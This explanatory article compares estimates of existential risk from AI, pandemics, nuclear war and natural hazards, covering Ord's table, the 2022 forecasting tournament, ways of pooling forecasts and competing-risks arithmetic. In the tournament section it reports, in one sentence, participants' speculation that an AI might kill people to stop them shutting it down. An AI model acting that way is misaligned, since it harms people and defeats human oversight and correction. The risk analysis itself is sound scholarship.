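# How economic and expert models compare existential risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes

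## What counts as an existential risk, and how is it measured?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. The usual candidates are nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), extreme climate change, advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and natural events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Over the last two decades philosophers, forecasters and, more recently, economists have tried to estimate the probabilities of these hazards and compare them. The philosopher Toby Ord gave one of the fullest lists of estimates in *The precipice* (2020). He put the total risk over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, with about 1 in 10 for AI and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

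Other people who seem to have answered the same question arrive at totals many times lower. The gap comes partly from disagreement about the world and partly from people measuring different things. A reader can't tell how much each contributes without knowing what each number refers to.

### Extinction and other permanent losses

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), applied the term to anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. He set such events apart from disasters he called endurable. A conventional world war, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, would be horrific, but humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later sorted existential risks into four classes:

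- extinction;
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never gets near the technology it could have had, for instance because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it;
- flawed realisation, where humanity gets there but in a dismal form that nobody can repair;
- subsequent ruination, where things go well at first and humanity then loses it all.

Ord has a simpler list of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

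In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) thinks a useful definition has to cover more than extinction, because other outcomes could be about as bad. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed without bringing extinction any closer. Extinction itself also needs careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, since the universe will not support life forever, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. And if our descendants evolve into a different species, that need not be a loss.

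Existential catastrophes short of extinction are hard to identify when they happen. If the definition depends on what the future actually loses, people living under a new world dictatorship could not be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because they could not know whether the dictatorship would last forever. It is similarly hard to know whether a collapse would be permanent. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably rebuild itself even after a complete breakdown, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would fail.

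The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest forecasting exercise on existential risk, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The tournament defined "extinction" as a world population below 5,000, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute. The organisers may have asked about head counts because a forecasting question needs an outcome that somebody can check.

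Economists also tend to use definitions close to extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define an existential catastrophe as immediate extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. This makes the mathematics easier, because there is no welfare to add up after the catastrophe. But the definition is much narrower than Bostrom's, which also counts a civilisation that stays comfortable for ever at roughly today's level of technology as an existential catastrophe.

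### Catastrophes that humanity survives

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large part of humanity, but proposed thresholds vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, and another of the deaths of 10% of the world's population. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples. The tournament's organisers asked about more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

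The tournament's 10% threshold is about 800 million people today, eighty times the 10-million threshold. Covid-19 falls between the two. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, puts its toll at more than 25 million and says it was not an existential risk. The 1918 influenza, which ÓhÉigeartaigh says killed 1–5% of the world's population, also falls short of 10%. It is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet the tournament's threshold. *The Extinction Tournament* says the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades rather than five years. Researchers can therefore estimate how often the 10-million threshold is met from several cases in the twentieth century alone, but they may have no past cases for the tournament's.

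Ranking catastrophes by death toll, with existential catastrophe at the top, works well enough for wars and plagues but not for a permanent dictatorship. Such a regime could in principle take over with few deaths, and so be existential without meeting a threshold based on deaths. Neither of the tournament's two questions, on extinction and on mass death, would cover such a case.

### Outcome, horizon and condition

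Every estimate needs an outcome (what has to happen), a time horizon (by when) and a condition (what the estimator assumes about the world in the meantime, for example that nobody takes new precautions). Two estimates are directly comparable only if they share all three.

An estimate can change greatly depending on which outcome it measures, even when the forecasters and time horizon are the same. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and the chance of extinction at 1%. Yet different outcomes are easily confused when a figure is quoted elsewhere. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, describes extinction as the loss of the whole species with no survivors, and then gives 1 in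 6 as Ord's odds of "such a catastrophe". Ord's 1 in 6 also covers collapses and dystopias with many survivors, so his odds of extinction alone must be lower.

Conditions are easier to overlook because estimators often leave them unstated. Ord states that his figures already allow for humanity waking up to these dangers and making substantial efforts against them; under business as usual, he would put the total risk at about twice his 1 in 6. Sometimes the condition is an event. After the tournament, its organisers asked some participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, while the same people gave 0.225% for extinction caused by AI without it.

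Bostrom takes the probability of an existential catastrophe to be the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence. It can't be measured as a frequency, because nobody can observe many Earths and count how many end. Bostrom adds that the observer must allow for mistakes in the analysis itself. When the calculated probability is very small, the reliability of the analysis can matter more than the figure it produces. Suppose a calculation gives a disaster a one-in-a-billion chance. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious error, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the error alone contributes a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated risk.

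Because these estimates are degrees of belief, they can change when the danger itself changes or when people learn more about it. Ord gives an example of each from climate change. Efforts to cut emissions have made the worst emissions paths less likely, which lowered the risk. Separately, scientists narrowed their range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which made extreme warming look less likely even though the physical danger had not changed.

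### The hazard rate

Different horizons are the easiest mismatch to correct, at least roughly. The tool is the hazard rate, *h*: the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through *T* years is exp(−*hT*), and the probability of a catastrophe within that time is

*P* = 1 − exp(−*hT*).

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use *h* = 0.1% a year as the present-day value in a worked example, as an illustration rather than an estimate. At that rate, over 100 years *hT* is 0.1 and exp(−0.1) is about 0.905, so *P* is about 9.5%. Multiplying 0.1% by 100 gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in later years even in cases where catastrophe has already struck. The error grows with time, and over 1,000 years multiplication gives 100% instead of the formula's 63%.

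A probability *P* over *T* years converts to a constant annual rate *h* = −ln(1 − *P*)/*T*. Ord's 1 in 6 over a century is equivalent to 0.18% a year. His horizon is 2120 and the tournament's is 2100. At the same annual rate, his figure over 80 years would be about 13.6%, still far above the superforecasters' 1% for extinction. The extra twenty years explain very little of the gap, so the rest must come from Ord's broader outcome, the conditions attached to the estimates, or disagreement.

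When the hazard rate changes over time, the same formula holds with *hT* replaced by the sum of the hazard over all the years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if the hazard rate never heads towards zero, this sum grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain, however small the annual rate. Humanity can have a very long future only if the present danger is a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk after which the risk falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

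### State risks and transition risks

A constant hazard rate suits state risks much better than transition risks. A state risk continues for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which traces the distinction to Bostrom, uses asteroids as an example. If nobody can deflect them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. The existence of nuclear arsenals is also a state risk. Humanity runs a transition risk only once, in passing from one condition to another, and the standard example is the arrival of very advanced AI.

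An annual average can be badly misleading for a transition risk. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that such AI arrives this century and a 10% chance that its arrival ends in catastrophe. The risk for the century is 8%, or a little over 0.08% a year if spread evenly. That annual figure is wrong for almost every individual year, because the hazard would be near zero long before the arrival and much higher around it. The choice of horizon also matters, since moving the end date by ten years may include or exclude the whole transition.

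State and transition risks also depend on time in different ways. State risk adds up the longer we wait, which is some reason to leave the dangerous condition quickly. Going through a transition faster might raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which every new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster. Developing technologies faster then brings the danger forward without changing how many of these risks are taken. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligent AI by one year would cut AI risk by about 1% and add only 0.0001% in natural risk. Delay still helps when nuclear war and climate change are included, but this depends on those state risks being as low as Ord thinks they are.

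Many real hazards combine state risk and transition risk. Widespread knowledge of how to engineer a pathogen is a state risk, and a laboratory experiment with unknown consequences is a transition risk, so "biological risk" has to include both.

### Most probable, most harmful, most worth spending on

The "biggest" risk can mean at least three things, namely the most probable catastrophe, the one with the greatest expected harm, or the one that most warrants additional spending.

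A disaster with a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity would cause 80 million expected deaths, compared with 40 million for a disaster with a 0.5% chance of killing everybody. The second is far worse, however, if we also count people who would otherwise have lived later and assume that humanity would recover fully from the first. On Bostrom's most conservative figure, the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives, so a 0.5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 50 trillion lives. Similar reasoning underlies Derek Parfit's claim, which Bostrom quotes, that the difference between a war killing 99% of people and one killing 100% is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war.

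Greaves notes that on some "person-affecting" views, which judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, it is less clear how bad it is if future people never exist. Greaves also notes that extinction may not be bad at all on views that prioritize preventing suffering. So people who agree on every probability can still disagree about which risk does the most harm.

Deciding where to spend money requires facts beyond each risk's probability and harm, mainly how much a given sum would reduce the risk and how much money already goes to it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that Ord's estimates cover the scale of each problem but not how tractable or neglected it is. The tournament's superforecasters evidently treated probability and spending as separate questions. Hadshar reports that they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global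 catastrophe by 2100, yet gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000.

### Judgements and models

The probabilities come mostly from judgement. Researchers survey experts or run forecasting tournaments, or an individual author such as Ord weighs the evidence and estimates a number. Ord warns that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* reasonably finds even that margin surprisingly confident for this topic.

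Economic models instead start from a hazard rate and derive what a society should do about it, or how growth would change it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, for example, Growiec and Prettner (2025) let the extinction hazard rise as AI makes the economy grow. In one version the hazard rises up to a fixed ceiling, and they ask how high a ceiling a planner would accept in exchange for the extra consumption. A fairly risk-averse planner would accept only a very low ceiling, however fast the growth. This result describes how much risk would be tolerable and does not estimate how much risk there is.

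When modellers want a realistic probability, they usually borrow one from expert judgements. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes its 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war from Ord's *The precipice*, which is also the source of the 1 in 6 in Leigh's lecture. An alarming result from an economic model that uses Ord's numbers is therefore not independent evidence for them, and treating it as such would count his judgement twice.

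## How do experts and forecasters rank the risks?

Economists take expert judgements about these risks from a few surveys and lists. Most of these rank AI first among possible causes of human extinction this century. They differ on what comes second, and on whether AI also ranks first for disasters that most people would survive.

### The 2008 survey and Ord's table

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire in which people at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for extinction was 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from engineered pandemics and 1% from nuclear war. It was also 5% from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that would build things atom by atom. The median for extinction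 from any cause was 19%.

The typical respondent gave nuclear war a 10% chance of killing at least a billion people and AI a 5% chance. AI also got 5% for extinction. Respondents apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, whereas about nine in ten nuclear wars on that scale would leave survivors.

The survey is weak evidence about the size of any of these risks. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are probably more worried about them than other experts are. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Later rankings no longer list nanotechnology separately, so the list partly reflects what people worried about in 2008.

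Ord's table in *The precipice* is longer. It gives his probability that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe by 2120.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
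| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI is AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Ord rounds heavily, so the tie between nuclear war and climate change doesn't mean much, but rounding can't explain the hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war. That gap exists largely because Ord thinks humanity would probably survive a nuclear war and eventually recover. A ranking of only named hazards omits dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and Ord gives those the same odds as engineered pandemics, more than thirty times the odds he gives nuclear war.

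In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord mostly described how the main risks had changed rather than giving new odds. He thought that climate risk had fallen, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race had raised nuclear risk. These changes would break the tie between the two in his table, but nuclear risk would have to rise enormously to come close to the risk from AI.

### The 2022 tournament

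The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, argued about their forecasts, and wrote a shared document with the best case for the team's median and plausible cases for higher and lower figures. They kept revising their own forecasts throughout, and the published medians for AI and nuclear weapons come from the last stage.

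The organisers wanted to pay people for accuracy, but forecasts for 2100 can't be checked until then, and nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better the closer those predictions came. They offered separate prizes for well-argued reasons.

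Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what others will forecast, and it is unclear how closely that skill is related to predicting the future. The best scorers tended to give lower risk estimates. According to Hadshar, the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 0.24% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, which could explain their advantage without any special insight into the risks.

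The table below gives the median probabilities for 2100. The figures come from Hadshar and two companion accounts, Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. "Specialists" are experts on the hazard in that row, except in the last row, which covers specialists of every kind.

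| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | – | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

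The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity, but thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe gives a crude estimate that about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 1 in 54 nuclear ones. Participants noted that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that people on remote islands or the Arctic tundra would be unlikely targets. Some thought an AI might pursue goals that made the whole planet uninhabitable, or kill people to stop them shutting it down. Others replied that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill people in remote places.

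The ranking also depends on the year the forecast runs to. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear weapons and 0.0001% from AI, but for 2050 they put AI higher, at 0.03% against 0.01%. They considered nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe at every date, though the gap shrank from fiftyfold for 2030 to less than twofold for 2100. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and nobody has updated them since.

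Each row in the specialists' columns comes from different people. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 8%. AI could come first because AI experts are more pessimistic in general, or because people choose a field whose subject frightens them, even if no individual had compared the two risks. The superforecasters' columns are closer to a real ranking because largely the same people answered every question.

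### The pathogen questions

The figures for pathogens are the weakest part of the table. The organisers worried that participants who discussed how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity might come up with dangerous ideas and write them down. They therefore asked the pathogen questions only in surveys before and after the main tournament, where participants gave no written reasons.

Fourteen biorisk experts, eight of whom were graduate students, answered the first survey. The medians in the table come from the second survey, which only seven answered. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so one or two different volunteers could have changed it substantially. Williams warns that even the full group was unlikely to represent the field, because the organisers had looked for some experts interested in existential risk.

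The two groups moved further apart on engineered pathogens between the surveys. The superforecasters cut their median estimate of extinction risk by about a factor of ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly, which left the experts' median a hundred times higher. Among the specialists, biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a median 1% chance of causing extinction, and nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 0.55%. These medians do not match Williams's statement that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear weapons, though the statement is true of the superforecasters.

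Pandemics also rank much higher if losing 1% of humanity, rather than 10%, counts as a catastrophe. In the main tournament, the organisers asked about a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 4% chance of doing this, five times their figure for the 10% threshold, and natural pathogens a 3.63% chance.

### How far the tournament agrees with earlier rankings

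Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree on how nuclear war compares with natural hazards. Ord thinks it is 10 times as dangerous, and the superforecasters 17 times. They differ much more on AI, which Ord thinks is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters five times. Hadshar's claim that they agree about the ratios between the risks and differ only on their absolute size is therefore wrong for AI.

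Ord and the superforecasters also disagree about which risk ranks second. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear weapons at about 7 times the risk from engineered pathogens. Ord's broader definition of the outcome probably makes this disagreement harder to explain, because it includes a nuclear war that permanently ruins civilisation without killing everybody.

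The specialists rank AI as the greatest extinction risk, followed by engineered pathogens and then nuclear weapons. The 2008 survey and Ord put these three hazards in the same order, but the sources overlap a lot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rankings would be. Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which published the 2008 survey. The tournament's question pages listed both his estimates and the survey's as background for participants. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which Ord's views on existential risk are influential. A reader cited these percentages from the full report in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

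### Debate did not bring the groups together

The organisers hoped that specialists would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring judgement, and the two groups would converge. *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, observes that they did not converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments.

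Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed. People may feel freer to do that when a forecast is too distant for anyone to embarrass them by checking it. As evidence, Karger and colleagues note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The overestimates suggest some bias. The extreme forecasts are weaker evidence, since anyone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

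Participants who commented on the announcement had more practical explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and typically waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects properly in a written comment thread and would have preferred calls. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and hence to arguments for high risk, though nobody has tested this.

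People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement must therefore be about how fragile humanity is in general, which evidence about AI alone would not settle. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and short-run accuracy, so results on the questions that have already resolved don't identify the better group either.

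### Medians, means and zeros

When forecasters disagree this much, the ranking can depend on how their forecasts are combined. The tournament's headline figures are medians, so they reflect the middle forecast regardless of how extreme the others are. If the tournament had used means, a few high forecasts could have largely determined the results.

The geometric mean of odds is a third option. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds of all *n* forecasters together and takes the *n*th root:

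*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The pooled probability is then *O*/(1 + *O*). This method gives a forecast ten times lower than the rest as much weight as one ten times higher, whereas the low forecast has little effect on an arithmetic mean.

Suppose three forecasters all give nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, but give AI 0.0001%, 0.2% and 10%. The median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds all give 0.1% for nuclear war, but for AI they give 0.2%, 3.4% and about 0.06% respectively. AI therefore ranks above nuclear war by the median, far above it by the mean, and below it by the geometric mean, even though the forecasts are the same.

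None of the three is right for every purpose. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one forecaster is right but can't tell which. The geometric mean is attractive because if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double. A few careless or eccentric answers can't easily distort the median, which matters in a long tournament with tired volunteers.

If the most sceptical forecaster in the example says zero instead of 0.0001%, the geometric mean falls to zero regardless of the other two forecasts, while the median stays the same and the mean hardly changes. An analyst could drop the zero, which gives a geometric mean of about 1.5% for AI, or replace it with one in a trillion, which gives about 0.0006%. But dropping it discards the most sceptical opinion, and any replacement is arbitrary. Taken literally, a zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind,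 so many people who enter it probably mean that the risk is too small to bother with.

*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of individual forecasts from the tournament, counts 31 forecasts of zero on four extinction questions. They made up about 3% to 6% of the answers, and superforecasters gave 25 of them. Leaving out the zeros therefore removes mostly superforecasters' answers and shifts the pooled figure towards the experts' forecasts.

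In the same analysis, the most optimistic forecasters ranked the risks differently from the typical forecaster. The median forecast of annual extinction risk was higher for AI than for nuclear weapons. But at the 5th percentile of each hazard's forecasts above zero, the level that only one in twenty of those forecasts falls below, the risk from nuclear weapons was about seven times the risk from AI.

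The tournament's confidence intervals don't capture this spread. They measure how precisely the sample estimates each group's median, not how far apart the individual forecasters were or how wrong all of them might be. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% interval was only two to five times the lower end, depending on the group.

No averaging method can correct a bias that most forecasters share, and the wording of a question can introduce a very large one. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds. The two versions also gave different example probabilities, which may have contributed. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, since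 many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but even a small fraction of that gap would be enough to change the ranking of the hazards if it affected some questions more than others.

### Assessments without a single ranking

Government-oriented researchers have been more reluctant to put every hazard on one scale. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) by RAND, an American research organisation, covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers estimated likelihoods and consequences only where they thought it feasible, and different people handled different hazards.

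RAND was more willing to judge the direction of change. It found that overall global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably increase further over the coming decade, while the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes should stay constant. The increase must therefore come from hazards that human activity affects. These trends are useful for planning, but they don't show which risks are largest, because a fast-growing risk can still be smaller than a constant one.

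The newer *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* came out in December 2025. Its five threats include climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction and the use of AI in military decision-making, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). That last category is much narrower than "AI" in the other rankings. Ord's entry covers AI with the wrong goals, and the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI in any way, so AI's rank can mean different things on each list.

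### The Lancet Commission

The most recent large comparison comes from the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*. The Commission published its report in October 2026 after three years of work. It identified 17 threats and singled out two as having "extinction potential" before 2100: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to make biological weapons.

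The Commission ranked the other 15 threats by disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that each of the 15 could account for more than a billion avoidable DALYs between 2025 and 2100. A billion DALYs is roughly the toll of two Covid-19 pandemics. Avoidable DALYs are the difference in DALYs between the best and worst futures that the Commission considered plausible.

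Obesity, a category that also includes poor diet and low physical activity, ranks first at 23.1 billion avoidable DALYs. Low educational attainment and income inequality come next. The list also includes smoking, high blood pressure, antimicrobial resistance, conventional war, naturally occurring pandemics and climate change. For climate change, *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) gives a loss of about 1.89 billion more DALYs if emissions keep growing than if they stay low, which is about a twelfth of the figure for obesity.

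These numbers can't be added together, because the Commission estimated each threat separately and the threats overlap. Somebody with little education may also smoke and have high blood pressure, so the same lost years are counted more than once. The ranking also measures how much the outcome could vary, so a terrible problem that no plausible policy would change could rank low.

The Commission left asteroids and supervolcanoes off the list because they are very unlikely this century. It also left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, because nobody has created it and it is too early to quantify the risk.

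For AI, the Commission relied on the 2022 tournament. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Commission gives a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2100 according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists, and traces both figures to the tournament. These are the 0.38% and 3% in the table above, so they add no new evidence about AI, and they were four years old when the Commission published them. Cribb says AI experts collectively put the extinction risk at 10%, but this conflicts with Anderson's account and the tournament's results. The tournament's question covered AI in general, so the figures don't measure malicious use specifically.

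The Commission's list is hard to compare with Ord's because they group risks differently. Engineered pandemics rank second among the named hazards in Ord's table but have no separate entry among the Commission's 17. The Commission puts biological weapons made with AI under malicious AI. Counting these weapons under AI instead of pandemics makes the risk from AI look larger and the risk from pandemics look smaller, although the danger is the same.

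The DALY ranking does not include the two extinction threats, but a rough calculation can put AI on the same scale. Suppose extinction killed 9 billion people and each lost 40 years of healthy life, for a total of 360 billion DALYs. At the superforecasters' 0.4% the expected loss is about 1.4 billion DALYs, and at the specialists' 3% it is about 11 billion, both well below obesity's 23.1 billion. The comparison is loose, since the obesity figure is a gap between two scenarios and the AI figure is an expected loss. The calculation also counts only people alive at the time of the catastrophe. If the lives of later generations count as well, even the lower probability puts AI far ahead.

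## How do separate risks combine into a total?

Ord's estimates for the eleven hazards in his table add up to 19.0%, but he puts the total risk at 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Some gap is expected, because adding the estimates counts a future twice if two of the hazards would strike in it. The size of the gap depends on how the hazards affect one another. Those relationships also determine how much of the total to attribute to AI, pandemics or war, and can change how these causes rank.

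### Independent risks

Two hazards are independent if learning that one will strike tells you nothing about whether the other will. The chance of escaping both is then the chance of escaping one multiplied by the chance of escaping the other. For *n* independent hazards with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the probability that at least one strikes is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

On Ord's figures, humanity has a 90% chance of escaping a catastrophe from AI, 96.7% each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made risks, 98% for other human-made risks, and about 99.7% for the remaining seven hazards together. Multiplying these gives an 82.2% chance of escaping everything, or a total risk of 17.8%. That is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. Adding the risks instead gives 1 in 5.3, which would round to 1 in 5. The closer match from multiplying hints that Ord may have treated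 the risks as roughly independent, but his figures are too heavily rounded to confirm it.

Even if the risks aren't independent, the total can't exceed the sum of their probabilities or fall below the largest one. It equals the sum only if no two hazards would ever strike in the same future, and it equals the largest probability if the other hazards strike only in futures where the most likely one does too. With Ord's figures, the total must therefore be between 10% and 19.0%. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, and forecasters' estimates differ by much more than that.

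The formula treats each hazard as if its chance of striking did not depend on the others, but humanity can go extinct only once. Medical statisticians call this problem "competing risks". *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient who cannot die of prostate cancer because he has already died of cardiovascular disease.

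The competing-risks version gives each cause its own hazard rate *h*ᵢ. Del Sole, Lijoi and Prünster (2026), in *Principled Estimation and Prediction with Competing Risks*, make each rate conditional on no cause of any kind having struck before. Let *H* be the sum of all the rates, and suppose they stay constant. The chance of surviving every cause until time *t* is exp(−*Ht*), so the chance that cause *i* strikes in a short interval d*t* just after that is *h*ᵢ exp(−*Ht*) d*t*. Adding up these chances from now until time *T* gives

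*P*ᵢ = (*h*ᵢ/*H*)(1 − exp(−*HT*)).

The second bracket is the total risk, and the formula divides it among the causes in proportion to their hazard rates. Unlike Ord's figures, these parts add up exactly to the total.

Ord's 10% for AI is equivalent to a constant rate of about 0.105% a year, out of 0.197% a year for all causes. AI therefore accounts for 53.6% of the 17.8% total, or 9.6 percentage points. Constant rates are unrealistic for AI, but the result doesn't depend much on them. AI would contribute the full 10 points if any AI catastrophe came before any other catastrophe could, and 9.1 points if it came at the end of the century.

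### Share against cause elimination

Removing the risk from AI while leaving every other hazard unchanged would lower the total from 17.8% to 8.7%. This drop of 9.1 percentage points is AI's cause-elimination effect. For independent risks, the effect equals the cause's own probability multiplied by the chance of escaping all the others, here 10% × 91.3%.

The same estimates therefore give three figures for AI. The chance that AI would cause a catastrophe if nothing else could is 10%, which Young and colleagues call the net risk. The chance that AI causes one while the other hazards are also present is 9.6%, called the crude risk. Dividing the crude risk by the total risk gives AI's share of the total. Removing the risk from AI would lower the total by 9.1 percentage points.

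The gain from removing AI risk is smaller than AI's crude risk because some futures that avoid an AI catastrophe would still suffer another one before the end of the century. According to *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026), a higher rate for one type of event necessarily lowers the probabilities of the others. Conversely, removing AI risk raises the crude risk from engineered pandemics from 3.1% to 3.2%, even though pathogens are no more dangerous.

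These differences are small because most of Ord's risks are small. They are much larger for a pessimist who thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and everything else combined has another 50%. If the two are independent, the total is 75%, and removing AI lowers it by only 25 points. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives a bleaker example, with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% by five points, to 9%, gives an overall survival chance of 3.6%, whereas raising the 40% by forty points, to 80%, gives only 3.2%.

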